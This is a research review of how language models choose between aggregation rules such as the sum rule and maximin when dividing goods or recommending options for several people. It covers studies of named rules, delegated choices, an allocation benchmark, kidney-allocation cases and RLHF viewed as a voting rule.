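Instead of accepting a model's default, a user who wants a particular balance between people can name the aggregation rule, reserve the choice of rule, or delegate it to the model. Du tested all three approaches on recent models, using problems in which the sum rule and maximin favor different options. The models made no errors when applying a named rule, and they nearly always asked when the user had reserved the choice. When the user delegated the choice, the outcome depended on the model and the dataset. Older models made many more mistakes with named rules, especially when they had to construct a division instead of picking an option.

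### One option for two people

In one of Du's problems, the user and another person need one option to share. Each has rated five options from 0 to 10.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Other person | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Lowest | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The sum rule picks C. Maximin picks D, and so does Nash welfare, since 4 × 4 is more than 1 × 9. Power means switch from D to C as the exponent rises past 0.5, because √1 + √9 = √4 + √4. Choosing C is therefore stronger evidence of concern for the total than choosing (80, 40) was in the three-good problem, where any exponent between −1.07 and 1.42 gave that answer.

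Du generated 1,000 sets of ratings at random and took another 1,000 from MovieLens, pairing people who had rated five of the same films. The two rules conflict in 600 of each 1,000 sets. In another 200, both people have the same favorite, and in the remaining 200 their favorites differ but the rules agree. Du chose these proportions, so they don't show how often the rules conflict in practice.

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus each saw every problem under three instructions, for a total of 18,000 responses:

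- Unspecified: the user asks for a joint recommendation and says nothing about how to combine the ratings.
- Reserved: the user tells the model not to decide how to trade off the two people's preferences, and to consult the user if reasonable approaches could lead to different choices.
- Delegated: the user lets the model choose a reasonable way of combining the preferences and asks for a recommendation with a brief explanation.

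The word "fair" doesn't appear in Du's descriptions of these instructions, so the results for the unspecified instruction are best read as responses to "choose for us". Asking for a fair choice could produce different results.

### Applying a named rule

In a separate test, Du told each model to solve 250 of the random conflict problems, once with the sum rule and once with maximin. All 1,500 answers were correct. A model that ignored the instruction and always used one rule would have scored 50%, because the rules disagree in every one of these problems. With 250 trials for each model and rule, a true error rate of about 1% could still have gone unnoticed.

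The arithmetic was easy, since each problem had only ten ratings. *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity* (Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile, 2025) tested four small open models on problems with 10 to 400 ratings, from groups of two, four or eight people choosing among 5 to 50 items. Each prompt explained one of four rules, including the sum rule and maximin, and the model had to name the winning item. Accuracy began to fall above 100 ratings, though some models did better than others. Listing the ratings by person instead of by item also affected accuracy.

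The scoring was lenient with ties, counting an answer as correct if it included any of the winners. Under maximax, which picks the item with the highest single rating, this makes large problems easier to guess. If eight people give 50 items random whole-number ratings from 0 to 10, just over half of the items will receive at least one 10, so a random pick would be right more than half the time.

Waterschoot and colleagues also tried to help the largest of the four models, Phi-4, with the 50-item problems. Giving it three solved examples of the same rule significantly improved its accuracy, but asking it for an explanation or replacing the item numbers with film titles made no difference.

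### Silence, reservation and delegation

The next table shows how often Du's models recommended an option in the conflict problems, and how many of those recommendations matched the sum rule. Almost all the other recommendations matched maximin.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made a recommendation: unspecified | 93.3% | 97.9% | 96.1% |
| Made a recommendation: reserved | 0.08% | 0% | 0% |
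| Made a recommendation: delegated | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Matched the sum rule, random ratings: unspecified | 95.5% | 43.9% | 59.2% |
| Matched the sum rule, random ratings: delegated | 79.2% | 52.8% | 81.0% |
| Matched the sum rule, film ratings: unspecified | 55.6% | 26.9% | 60.9% |
| Matched the sum rule, film ratings: delegated | 58.3% | 40.5% | 86.0% |

If a user says nothing about the rule, the models will usually answer without asking which one the user wants. They are able to ask, since they did so almost every time users reserved the choice for themselves. They also explained which option each way of combining the ratings would produce.

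The models still made some recommendations under the reserving instruction. When both people had the same favorite, GPT recommended it in every case, Claude in 98.5% and Qwen in 82.8%. Qwen's failure to recommend it in the remaining cases is hard to defend, since neither person preferred another option.

The models varied more when the favorites differed but the sum rule and maximin agreed. Claude made a recommendation in 65.3% of these cases, Qwen in 20.3% and GPT in only 1.0%. With two people, an option that has both the highest total and the highest minimum also has the highest power mean for every exponent of 1 or below, including Nash welfare. A planner would need a different kind of criterion to prefer another option. For example, a planner who wanted the smallest gap would choose (5, 5) over (6, 10). GPT's caution was therefore useful only to users who cared about equality for its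 own sake or wanted to give one person more weight.

Delegation had no consistent effect across models on which rule the choices matched. Claude and Qwen moved toward the sum rule on both datasets. GPT moved away from it on the random ratings and showed no reliable change on the film ratings. The delegating instruction also asked for an explanation, which could have changed the choices by itself. But if the models chose whichever rule was easiest to explain, all three should have moved in the same direction.

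Some of the variation was noise. Rerunning an identical prompt changed the choice in 8.0% of cases for GPT, 10.0% for Qwen and 20.4% for Claude. Describing the options as restaurants or trips changed GPT's choice in about 15% of cases and Qwen's in 14% to 18%, which suggests a framing effect on top of the noise. Claude's choice changed in 20.0% of cases for restaurants and 24.0% for trips, about the same as when the prompt was identical.

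### A named criterion and the word "fair"

Cookson and colleagues compared three ways of giving the 2024 models a goal for dividing 15 goods among five people. The first asked for a fair division without defining fairness. The second introduced EF1 as a fairness criterion and defined it mathematically. The third described the same condition as a combinatorial problem, without mentioning fairness or the allocation of goods.

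Defining fairness as EF1 raised the EF1 scores of all three models, but the scores still fell as the total value each person placed on the goods became more unequal. Multiplying all of one person's values by the same number doesn't change who envies whom, so a model that applied only EF1 would probably have scored about as well. The models were apparently still comparing values between people, as they would if they gave weight to total value or gave each good to the person who valued it most.

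With the combinatorial prompt, the EF1 scores of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed stable as the totals diverged, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet continued to favor the total. Cookson and colleagues recommend stating a criterion as a mathematical objective without referring to fairness, so that the model doesn't mix it with its own ideas about fairness. The results support this advice for two of the three models. They don't establish that the word "fair" caused the problem, because the combinatorial prompt also removed the people and the goods. A model may be less likely to look for the highest bidder when nothing in the prompt resembles an auction.

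The earlier draft by Cookson and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion. Its prompts defined fairness as EF1, the largest Nash welfare or the largest total utility. Asking for EF1 improved the EF1 score only for GPT-4o, whose total utility fell significantly. The draft recommended leaving "fair" undefined for Claude and Gemini.

Much of the difference probably comes from the data. With the draft's 0-to-10 values and five goods per person, giving each good to the highest bidder would usually leave everyone with a reasonable share. That left less for an EF1 instruction to correct than in the published study, where some people could be outbid on nearly everything.

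In the draft, Gemini also clearly failed to carry out a simple rule. Its divisions had no higher total when the prompt told it to maximize the total than when the prompt only asked it to be fair. But the models had to answer without written reasoning, so this result is weak evidence of what they could do with time to calculate.

### Aims, objectives and personas

Hosseini and Khanna first varied the aim without naming a criterion. They replaced the request for a fair division with a request for one that was "acceptable by all" or "most desirable", or simply for "an allocation". All three changes made the models choose the sum rule's division more often, although the increase for Claude with "acceptable by all" was only marginally significant. The sum rule fits "acceptable by all" poorly. In one problem, the division with the largest total gives three people 47, 93 and 20, and the third would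 have good reason to object.

"Most desirable" is the closest of these wordings to "serve the common good". With this wording, every model's most frequent answer in three of the four problems was the sum rule's division, but the same was true with "an allocation", which states no aim. The models may therefore have returned to their usual procedure when "fair" was removed, without reading "most desirable" as a request for the largest total. A tester could find out how models interpret "common good" or "overall welfare" by putting each phrase into the same conflict problems and comparing the answers with those for "fair" and for no stated aim.

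Hosseini and Khanna then named the criterion, either as an objective or through a persona that "cares" about it. The table shows how often each model met the criterion in the three-good problem, first with the objective and then with the persona.

| Criterion | A division that meets it | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | (80, 40) | 88%, 96% | 100%, 100% | 99%, 97% | 99%, 99% |
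| Maximin | (45, 65) | 71%, 41% | 87%, 59% | 40%, 15% | 31%, 6% |
| Envy-freeness | (45, 40) | 52%, 32% | 5%, 7% | 7%, 50% | 1%, 3% |
| Exact equality | (35, 35) | 16%, 26% | 12%, 9% | 1%, 9% | 1%, 1% |

The models could nearly always maximize the total, but they did much worse on the other criteria and rarely achieved exact equality. This ordering fits the shortcut explanation for their default choices.

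In Hosseini and Khanna's three-good problem, every model found the maximin division more often when given maximin as an objective than when given a persona that cares about the worst-off, by 25 to 30 percentage points. This suggests that the choice between objectives and personas matters more than Hosseini and Khanna concluded. Such a persona can still have other concerns, which the objective excludes.

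Different names for the same outcome could also produce very different results. In problem I7, which includes some money, the only maximin division is also the exactly equal one. Claude satisfied maximin in 77% of runs when that was the objective, but achieved exact equality in only 2% when equality was the objective. This may be because "equal" suggests splitting the money equally, whereas "maximin" directs attention to the person who needs it. In another test, three of the four models split the money equally between people with identical valuations, even though this left their utilities unequal.

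Giving the models an example sometimes worked better than naming the rule. Hosseini and Khanna showed them the three-good problem with its fair and efficient divisions listed, then asked for the fairest division in a new problem. On problem I2, Claude's answers satisfied maximin in at least 66% of runs and GPT-4o's in at least 37%, compared with 38% and 23% when maximin was the stated objective. But the example didn't lead the models to the equal division in I6, where that division doesn't also satisfy maximin.

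### Choosing between two payoffs

Models from the same period followed personas much more reliably when they didn't have to construct a division. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek on six of Charness and Rabin's dictator games, in which the model chooses between two pairs of payoffs. There were 100 plays for each persona and game. One persona cared only about the total payoff, one only about its own payoff and one only about "fairness between players".

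Llama tended to make selfish choices without a persona, while the other three models tended to choose the larger total. When given a persona, all four made the expected choice almost every time. Three of these models were also tested in Hosseini and Khanna's experiment, and they probably struggled there because they had to search for a suitable division.

One of the few exceptions depends on the definition of "fairness". When told to care only about fairness, Llama and DeepSeek did not choose (0, 0) over (800, 200). Horton and colleagues count this as a departure from the persona because they define the fair option as the one with the smaller gap. But a maximin planner would choose (800, 200), so the models may have followed the instruction under another reasonable definition, an ambiguity that the persona that cares only about the total doesn't have.

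A persona can also change a model's judgments of fairness, even when the prompt contains no fairness criterion. Horton and colleagues asked GPT-4 about a shop that raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm. About 82% of people in the original survey had called this unfair. When the prompt described the model as a socialist or leftist, GPT-4 judged the increase unfair or very unfair. It was more accepting when given a conservative or libertarian persona. A developer who gives a model a political identity for some other purpose may therefore change how it interprets "fair".

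No single named rule could reproduce the variety of people's choices in the six games, so Horton and colleagues looked for the mixture of personas that best matched them. The selfish persona received 51% to 56% of the weight and the total-maximizing one 37% to 49%. The fairness persona received 10% for GPT-4o and nothing for the other models. In a new set of two-stage games, these mixtures had roughly half the squared error of models with no persona.

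The number of possible answers helps to explain why the studies found such different levels of success.

| Test | Possible answers | Result with a named rule or persona |
|---|---|---|
| Horton and colleagues | 2 | Almost always the expected choice |
| Du | 5 | 100% correct |
| Waterschoot and colleagues | 5 to 50 | Accuracy falls above 100 ratings |
| Hosseini and Khanna, three-good problem | 27 | 1% to 100%, depending on the rule and model |
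| Cookson and colleagues | About 30 billion | EF1 scores improve but often still fall as totals diverge |

The models also changed between these tests. Newer models may well handle larger problems, but Du's perfect scores come from the easy end of the range, so they don't show that the newer models would find a maximin division of 15 goods.

### A formula, a question or a disclosed choice

Stating a formula works best when the people concerned already agree on what matters. Two friends who mainly want to avoid a film either would hate can ask for maximin. A current model will almost certainly apply it correctly to five films, and the friends can check the answer themselves.

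But even a formula can be ambiguous. In Du's example, the user's ratings add up to 11 and the other person's to 21. If the model first rescales the ratings so that each person's total is 1, option C scores 1/11 + 9/21, or about 0.52, and option D scores 4/11 + 4/21, or about 0.55, so D now has the larger sum. Someone who asks for the largest total must therefore also specify whether a 9 from one person means as much as a 9 from the other. Du avoided this problem in the random ratings by stating that the scale meant the same thing for both people.

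A division problem needs further instructions about ties and whether the model may discard goods. Anyone who can specify all this could have an ordinary program do the calculation. Cookson and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which a language model interprets people's preferences and spots likely mistakes, and a conventional algorithm then divides the goods. For large problems, this seems safer than relying on the model's arithmetic. The user still has to know which rule they want, which is harder, and many people who write "divide this fairly" have never considered the question.

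Having the model ask avoids that difficulty because the model can explain what each rule would do. Asking works well when the decision matters enough to justify a delay and everyone affected can take part. But it can lead to unnecessary questions, such as those GPT-5.6 Sol asked when the two rules agreed, and an agent working unattended may have nobody to ask.

Asking the user to choose the rule can favor the user. In the example, the user rates option C at 1 and option D at 4, while the other person rates C at 9. GPT-5.6 Sol told the user which option each approach led to before asking for a choice, so a selfish user could pick maximin just to get D. Asking both people wouldn't remove the conflict, since the other person has an equally selfish reason to support the sum rule. It would be better to ask before anyone knows which option each rule selects, which recreates a little of Rawls's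 veil of ignorance.

Letting the model choose and disclose its rule is the quickest option, and it suits decisions that are easy to reverse. In the example, all three of Du's models answered immediately when the user delegated the choice. GPT and Qwen recommended C and explained that it had the highest combined rating, while Claude recommended D because it had the highest minimum. Each explanation fits the choice, and a user who disagrees knows what to object to. However, two pairs of friends with identical ratings can get different recommendations because they use different models.

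A disclosed rule is useful only if the recommendation follows it. In the group-recommendation experiment by Waterschoot and colleagues, between 94% and 99% of Phi-4's explanations mentioned averaging the ratings. If Phi-4 had done so, its lists would have scored 1 for agreement with the sum rule's lists, but they scored 0.91 with 25 items and 0.81 with 75. For a short list of options, a user or a simple program can catch such a mismatch by applying the stated rule to the ratings.

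The model also has to describe the rule, not just name it. *Consensus vs. Dissent* (2026) lists six strategies for combining a group's preferences, and the one called "Fairness" lets people take turns choosing items. A user told only that the model had applied "Fairness" might reasonably assume it had protected the worst-off person or equalized everyone's satisfaction, but turn-taking guarantees neither.

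## Simulated allocators and applied decisions

Most of the tests so far give a model a single decision. An applied allocator makes many decisions in a row, sees the results, and often has to work out what counts as a benefit before weighing one person's benefit against another's. Researchers have begun to study such tasks with a simulated town, strategic dilemmas, a scheme for allocating health workers' phone calls, and choices between kidney patients. All of this work uses simulations or hypothetical cases, so it doesn't show how deployed systems allocate resources.

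### A mayor and twelve unequal workers

The *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* gives the model the role of mayor of a small town. In each of 63 cases, the mayor assigns 50 tasks, either mathematics problems or research questions, to twelve workers. The workers are smaller language models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, identified to the mayor only by code names. When a worker fails, the mayor can reassign the task to another worker, so a case takes roughly 100 assignments. The designers grouped tasks that the same workers tend to solve, so spreading work evenly persistently conflicts with achieving high output.

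The benchmark scores each mayor by

(1 − Gini) × return on investment.

The Gini coefficient measures how unequally the mayor distributed the assignments, from 0 for perfect equality to nearly 1 when one worker gets them all. The fairness term is 1 − Gini, which equals k/12 if k of the twelve workers share all the assignments equally. The return is the number of completed tasks divided by their cost, which depends on the length of the workers' answers and the speed of the models that produce them.

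Random assignment has a fairness of 0.817 and a return of 33.80. Multiplying them gives 27.61, close to the published score of 27.63. The product isn't always this close for the models. Multiplying Claude Sonnet 4's average fairness and return gives 33.8, but its published score is 27.98, presumably because the designers scored each case and then averaged the scores.

The table shows six of the 20 models along with the designers' simple strategies. The fairness strategy gives each task to the worker who has had the fewest so far, the efficiency strategy picks from the few workers with the best returns so far, and the hybrid strategy picks from the best six.

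| Allocator | Fairness | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness strategy | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Efficiency strategy | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS | 0.446 | 69.46 | 28.06 |
| Random assignment | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.483 | 61.65 | 27.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.525 | 48.20 | 24.20 |
| Grok 4 | 0.619 | 34.93 | 22.20 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |
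| Hybrid strategy | 0.534 | 34.25 | 17.01 |

Random assignment outscored 15 of the 20 models, and the fairness and efficiency strategies outscored all 20. The fairness strategy beat Grok 4 on both measures.

In the system prompt, the mayor was told to allocate work "fairly and efficiently", but not how much of one to give up for the other. After each assignment, the mayor saw the Gini coefficient, the overall return and a table of every worker's record. In the paper's sample table, each worker's return is labeled "high" or "low", but the number of tasks the worker has received has no such label. The benchmark therefore tests how a model balances two stated aims when the feedback draws somewhat more attention to efficiency, and it can't show what a model does when told only to be fair.

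### The claim of a utilitarian default

The paper concludes that most models have a strong utilitarian orientation by default, and the abstract of the version published in July 2026 repeats the claim. The models did distribute work unequally. Their fairness scores ranged from 0.415 to 0.637, the same as if they had shared all the work equally among about five to eight of the twelve workers.

A planner who accepts that much inequality for the sake of efficiency should get a high return, but the models didn't. Their returns ranged from 35 to 69, with a median of about 54, which is less than a quarter of the way from random assignment to the efficiency strategy. Even Hunyuan-TurboS, which had the highest return, got only 40% of the way. Lack of information explains little of the shortfall, because the efficiency strategy relies on the workers' past returns, which the mayor could also see.

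Part of the shortfall came from trusting test scores too much. Before the first task, the mayor receives a table of the workers' scores on standard AI tests. The prompt says the table includes the workers' costs, but it has no cost column. Some models kept favoring workers with good test scores even after the returns had begun to contradict those scores. Across the twelve workers, the number of tasks Grok 4 assigned had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the initial test scores and only 0.26 with actual returns. For DeepSeek-V3, the figures were 0.56 and 0.76. Favoring workers with high test scores but low returns is a mistake under both the sum rule and maximin.

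"Utilitarian" is also a poor label for the return on investment, because the return isn't the sum of anyone's utilities. According to the prompt, a worker earns a commission for each assignment, whether or not they complete it. If commissions are the benefit, every way of distributing 100 assignments yields the same total, so the sum rule ranks them all equally, as it does splits of a fixed pot in a dictator game. A mayor who wanted to maximize total commissions would favor workers who fail, since each failure allows another paid assignment. The return measures how well the town's project is going, and it could count toward a sum of utilities only if the prompt specified who benefits from the finished work.

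Even for the project, the worker with the highest return per unit of cost may not produce the largest net benefit. Suppose one worker completes nine tasks out of ten at a total cost of 3, and another completes four at a total cost of 0.5. The second has the higher return, 8 against 3. If a completed task is worth one unit of cost, the first produces the larger net benefit, 6 against 3.5. A model that chose the first worker would lose points for efficiency despite following the sum rule. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* uses "utilitarian" in another sense, to mean accepting harm to some people for the benefit of a larger number.

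### The score as an aggregation rule

The benchmark's score depends on a judgment about how much equality is worth. Amartya Sen proposed a similar index in the 1970s, average income times (1 − Gini). For two people, Sen's index equals a quarter of the higher income plus three-quarters of the lower one. Applied to the utilities in the three-good problem, it gives exactly 50 for both (80, 40) and (45, 65), so its weight on equality is exactly where a planner would switch from one allocation to the other.

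In Sen's index, however, both factors are calculated from the same incomes, while the benchmark multiplies how equally assignments are distributed by output per unit of cost. The benchmark also counts assignments rather than measuring well-being. A worker's tenth commission may matter less to them than their first, and some workers might prefer a day off.

The designers chose multiplication so that a mayor could not score well by pursuing one aim at the complete expense of the other. Their results suggest that it doesn't prevent this. The most unequal strategy in the table came second, and the hybrid strategy, which they included as a compromise, came last. The efficiency strategy was less than half as fair as the hybrid but scored higher because its return was more than three times as high.

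Random assignment gives every worker the same expected number of tasks. Its fairness score is below 1 only because chance spreads 100 assignments somewhat unevenly. A planner who cares about equal chances, as Diamond did in the kidney example, could reasonably call random assignment perfectly fair.

### Shorter answers and threats

The designers also limited the length of the mayor's explanations. With one-sentence answers, the distribution became more unequal for eight of nine models, and average fairness fell from 0.48 to 0.41. Returns rose for five models and fell for four, and the average return slipped from 55.1 to 54.3. Hunyuan-TurboS became much less fair, and its return dropped from 69 to 47. These detailed results don't support the statement in the paper's text that returns rose, which would fit its claim that models become more utilitarian when they think less.

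OpenAI's o3 gave answers of about 365 tokens both with and without the one-sentence limit, yet its return fell from 52 to 41 under the limit. Either the extra wording changed its behavior or results vary by that much between runs. In both cases, shorter reasoning is a doubtful explanation for changes of similar size in the other models. The abstract of the published version no longer mentions the length limits.

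Social pressure had a more consistent effect. For ten of the models, the designers added one of four passages to the prompt. A threat of dismissal for unfairness raised fairness by 0.08 on average and lowered the return by 6.3. A promise that fairness would strengthen the mayor's position raised fairness by the same amount and lowered the return by 7.3. The other two passages, about justice and shared values, raised fairness by only 0.02 to 0.03.

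The paper infers that models respond more to concrete consequences than to moral arguments. But the threat and the promise both begin with "You must be fair", while neither moral passage contains an instruction, so the models may have been following that instruction rather than responding to the consequences. A prompt with the instruction but no consequences would distinguish between these explanations and show how much "be fair" changes a model's behavior compared with "fairly and efficiently".

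### Dilemmas on which the rules agree

A benchmark can report "utilitarian accuracy" without giving evidence of which rule a model uses. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 stories about AI risks. In one story, two rival defense ministers each decide whether to limit autonomous weapons. Every story follows one of six classic two-player games, and the model chooses for each side separately. The models reached the outcome with the largest total payoff in 61% of cases.

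Cobben and colleagues point out that the sum rule, maximin and Nash welfare select the same outcome in 90% of the stories. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In all 490 stories of this type, mutual cooperation has the largest total and the highest minimum. A model that cooperates could therefore be following any of the three rules, while one that defects is following none of them.

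All the disagreements come from the 379 stories based on Chicken, in which two sides head for a collision and each wants the other to back down. Suppose each side gets 4 if both back down. If only one does, it gets 1 and the other gets 7. Both outcomes total 8, so the sum rule ranks them equally, while maximin ranks (4, 4) higher. If the bolder side gets 9 instead of 7, the sum rule ranks the unequal outcome higher and the two rules conflict. A third of the Chicken stories are ties like the first example. Only 6.1% are conflicts like the second, which is about 23 stories, or 1.5% of the benchmark.

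We can learn little even from those 23, because in the main test the models read a story without numbers. Cobben and colleagues redrew the payoffs at random but kept each side's ranking of the outcomes, and the sum rule's choice in Chicken changed in 67% of the redraws. A reader who knows only the rankings therefore can't tell which outcome has the larger total.

The models' written reasoning has the same limitation. In a sample of reasoning from four models, appeals to total welfare and appeals to the worst-off were both more common when the outcome was optimal, as one would expect when both support the same action.

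When Cobben and colleagues added explicit payoffs to their benchmark's Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken stories, the share of choices that produced the largest total payoff fell by 10.6 percentage points on average. When given only the payoffs, most models defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Parameters that researchers estimate from payoff tables alone may therefore understate how cooperative the same models are when a story describes the stakes.

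### Choosing the rule outside the model

In *Balancing Act*, Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024) took the choice of aggregation rule away from the language model. They simulated a program run by ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends weekly health messages to pregnant women and new mothers. Health workers phone some of the women to encourage them to keep listening. In the simulation, the workers can call 210 of 2,100 women each week for 12 weeks.

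An ordinary planning algorithm chooses whom to call by estimating how much a call would increase each woman's expected reward. The reward is a number that the program assigns to her listening. Suppose a health worker writes, "Prioritize low-income beneficiaries and older beneficiaries." One reward function might count only women who belong to both groups. Another might give a point for each characteristic, so that an older woman with a low income counts double. The two functions can produce very different call lists.

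The system works in three steps:

1. A language model, Gemini Pro, writes 20 candidate reward functions as computer code, using simulated results to improve on its earlier attempts.
2. A scorer rates how well each candidate serves each of the written priorities. The better of the two scorers simulates the resulting calls.
3. A power mean combines the ratings and selects a candidate. The user chooses the exponent, with the sum, Nash welfare and the minimum as the main options.

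With the simulation-based scorer, all three rules produced larger improvements for the priority groups than letting the language model pick the winning function. This was true whether Verma and colleagues measured the two groups' total improvement or the smaller of their two improvements. The language model sometimes picked a function that was worse for both groups than another available function. This agrees with the evidence from division problems that models from 2024 often overlooked better options.

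The separate selection step also helped limit side effects. For example, raising priority for low-income women can take calls away from women with more education. The table compares the two methods with and without an added request to keep other groups' shares unchanged. A larger shift means a larger unintended change in who benefits.

| Who selects the function | Request to avoid side effects | Total improvement for priority groups | Unintended shift |
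|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | No | 6.8% | 0.302 |
| Language model | Yes | −0.3% | 0.276 |
| Sum rule | No | 13.1% | 0.316 |
| Sum rule | Yes | 15.4% | 0.099 |

When the language model made the selections, the extra request eliminated the benefit to the priority groups and barely reduced the side effects. The side effects fell by about two-thirds, with no apparent downside, when the selections were made using the sum rule instead.

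Verma and colleagues also proved a limit on the loss from inaccurate ratings. If each rating is between α and 1/α times the true value, the selected function's true power mean is at least α² times the best available. The factor α is squared because the ratings may overstate the selected function's power mean and also understate the best one's. With α = 0.9, the loss can't exceed 19%.

The rule a user selects combines the priorities written in the prompt, not individual people, so choosing the minimum does not protect the worst-off woman. The prompt's wording determines which groups the rule considers, and the language model's code defines what counts as serving them. A group of 100 counts as much as a group of 1,000 if each has its own clause in the prompt. Within each group, the simulation adds up all the members' results, whichever rule the user selects.

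The results also depend on artificial data about the effects of calls. Verma and colleagues combined these data with real information about the women because ARMMAN had made too few calls to estimate the effects reliably. The choice of rule also arises outside language models. In *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control*, Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025) study it for automated systems that coordinate resources in general.

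### Who gets the kidney

In the ARMMAN simulation, a person specifies whose interests take priority, but *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) left that judgment to the models. It described two patients who needed the same kidney and asked nine models from 2024 and 2025 to choose between them. The human answers used for comparison came from earlier experiments, including *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020). The participants were not selected for medical training, and the cases omit practical matters such as organ compatibility.

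The first 14 cases varied the patients' age, drinking and number of dependents. When only age or only drinking differed, the models nearly always sided with most people, favoring the younger patient or the lighter drinker. GPT-4o also favored the patient with more dependents, as most people did, but Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a patient with one dependent over an otherwise identical patient with two in 92% of runs. Describing patient B before patient A changed Claude's preferred patient in about a third of the 14 cases but never changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

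A second set of cases covered every possible pairing of eight types of patient. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily, and was healthy or had skin cancer in remission. People generally put age ahead of drinking but made exceptions, for instance when the younger patient drank heavily and was in remission from cancer. The two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker.

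This strict order of priority resembles leximin, but leximin ranks people by how well off they are, while these models ranked characteristics. The order also changed for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which put drinking first when their earlier answers remained in the conversation and age first when each question was asked on its own.

In a third set, which earlier researchers had built around cases that divide people, the models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a patient would gain and the hours the patient would work after the transplant, and less to time on the waiting list and obesity.

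Most of these choices can't distinguish the sum rule from maximin, although the emphasis on years gained suggests the sum rule. Suppose the patients are 30 and 70 years old, and whoever is not chosen dies now. The table gives each patient's lifespan in years, with the younger patient first.

| Years the kidney would add | Kidney to younger | Kidney to older | Sum rule | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
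| 30 for the younger, 10 for the older | (60, 70) | (30, 80) | Younger | Younger |
| 5 for the younger, 15 for the older | (35, 70) | (30, 85) | Older | Younger |

In the first row, choosing the younger patient maximizes both the total years of life and the length of the shorter life. The rules choose different patients only in a case like the second row, which has to state how many years each patient would gain. The planner also has to decide whether to count whole lives or only future years. If only future years count, the patient who isn't chosen always has zero, so maximin ranks the two choices equally.

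The other attributes are even harder to convert into utilities. A planner might count heavy drinking against a patient because it could lower the patient's expected benefit, or because the planner holds the patient responsible for it. Dependents change how many people the decision affects, so a planner who adds up everyone's well-being could favor a parent because the total includes the children. The study therefore shows which characteristics give one person priority over another in a model's choices, but not whether the model adds up benefits or protects the worst-off.

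Human answers also varied more than the models' answers. Across the 14 cases, 17.3% of human answers went against the majority choice, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% for the models. This compares many people with repeated runs of a single model, and one person answering the same question 60 times might be just as consistent as a model. Dickerson and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that many users may consult the same deployed model. In that case, a patient whom one doctor would have accepted and another turned down could be turned down every time.

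When the prompt offered a coin toss as a third option, people used it across nearly all the cases, while the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it most among the models, but much less often than people. Other wordings of the third option, such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" and "I need more information", made little difference for most models.

Dickerson and colleagues interpret choosing the coin toss as indecision, but people may choose it for other reasons. In Fetzer's *Who gets the kidney?* (2026), a Penn State University article, Hosseini suggests that people may not want responsibility for the choice. A person could also, like Diamond, firmly prefer a fair draw. Asking participants whether they would pay a small amount to replace the coin toss with their own choice would help separate these motives.

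Training on human answers made the models toss the coin more often, but usually not in the same cases as people. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. When the coin toss was available, accuracy on new decisions by the same people rose from 45% to 66% for Qwen 3 14B, the best of the four. A simple decision tree fitted to the same data reached 64%. In more than 60% of the cases where the tuned models tossed the coin, the person had made a choice. The models also failed to toss the coin in more than 75% of the cases where the person had tossed it.

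## What preference training can teach about aggregation

Dickerson and colleagues trained models on people's decisions about kidneys. Developers also train most language models on more general human judgments, and the people who supply them often disagree. Training therefore has to combine their views by some rule, whether or not anyone chose it. That rule may or may not affect how the finished model divides goods.

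### How pooled choices become one score

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer pools many such choices and fits a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. Under the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater picks A over B is

1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

If 60% of raters pick answer A over answer B, A's fitted score is higher than B's by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving away from its earlier behavior. If A and B were equally likely before training, the odds of A afterward are 1.5^β, where a weaker penalty means a larger β. At β = 1, the model returns A 60% of the time, as if a randomly chosen rater decided each case. Wojtowicz and colleagues identify conditions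 under which pooled training amounts to such a "random dictatorship" on average. At β = 10, the model returns A 98% of the time, which is close to majority rule.

With more than two answers, the pooled score behaves like a voting rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys the theory. If the reward model has unlimited data and can give each answer any score, it ranks answers by their Borda scores, which measure how often each answer beats a randomly drawn alternative. If 55 of 100 raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 45 rank them B, C, A, then B has the highest Borda score, even though a majority prefers A to B.

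| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

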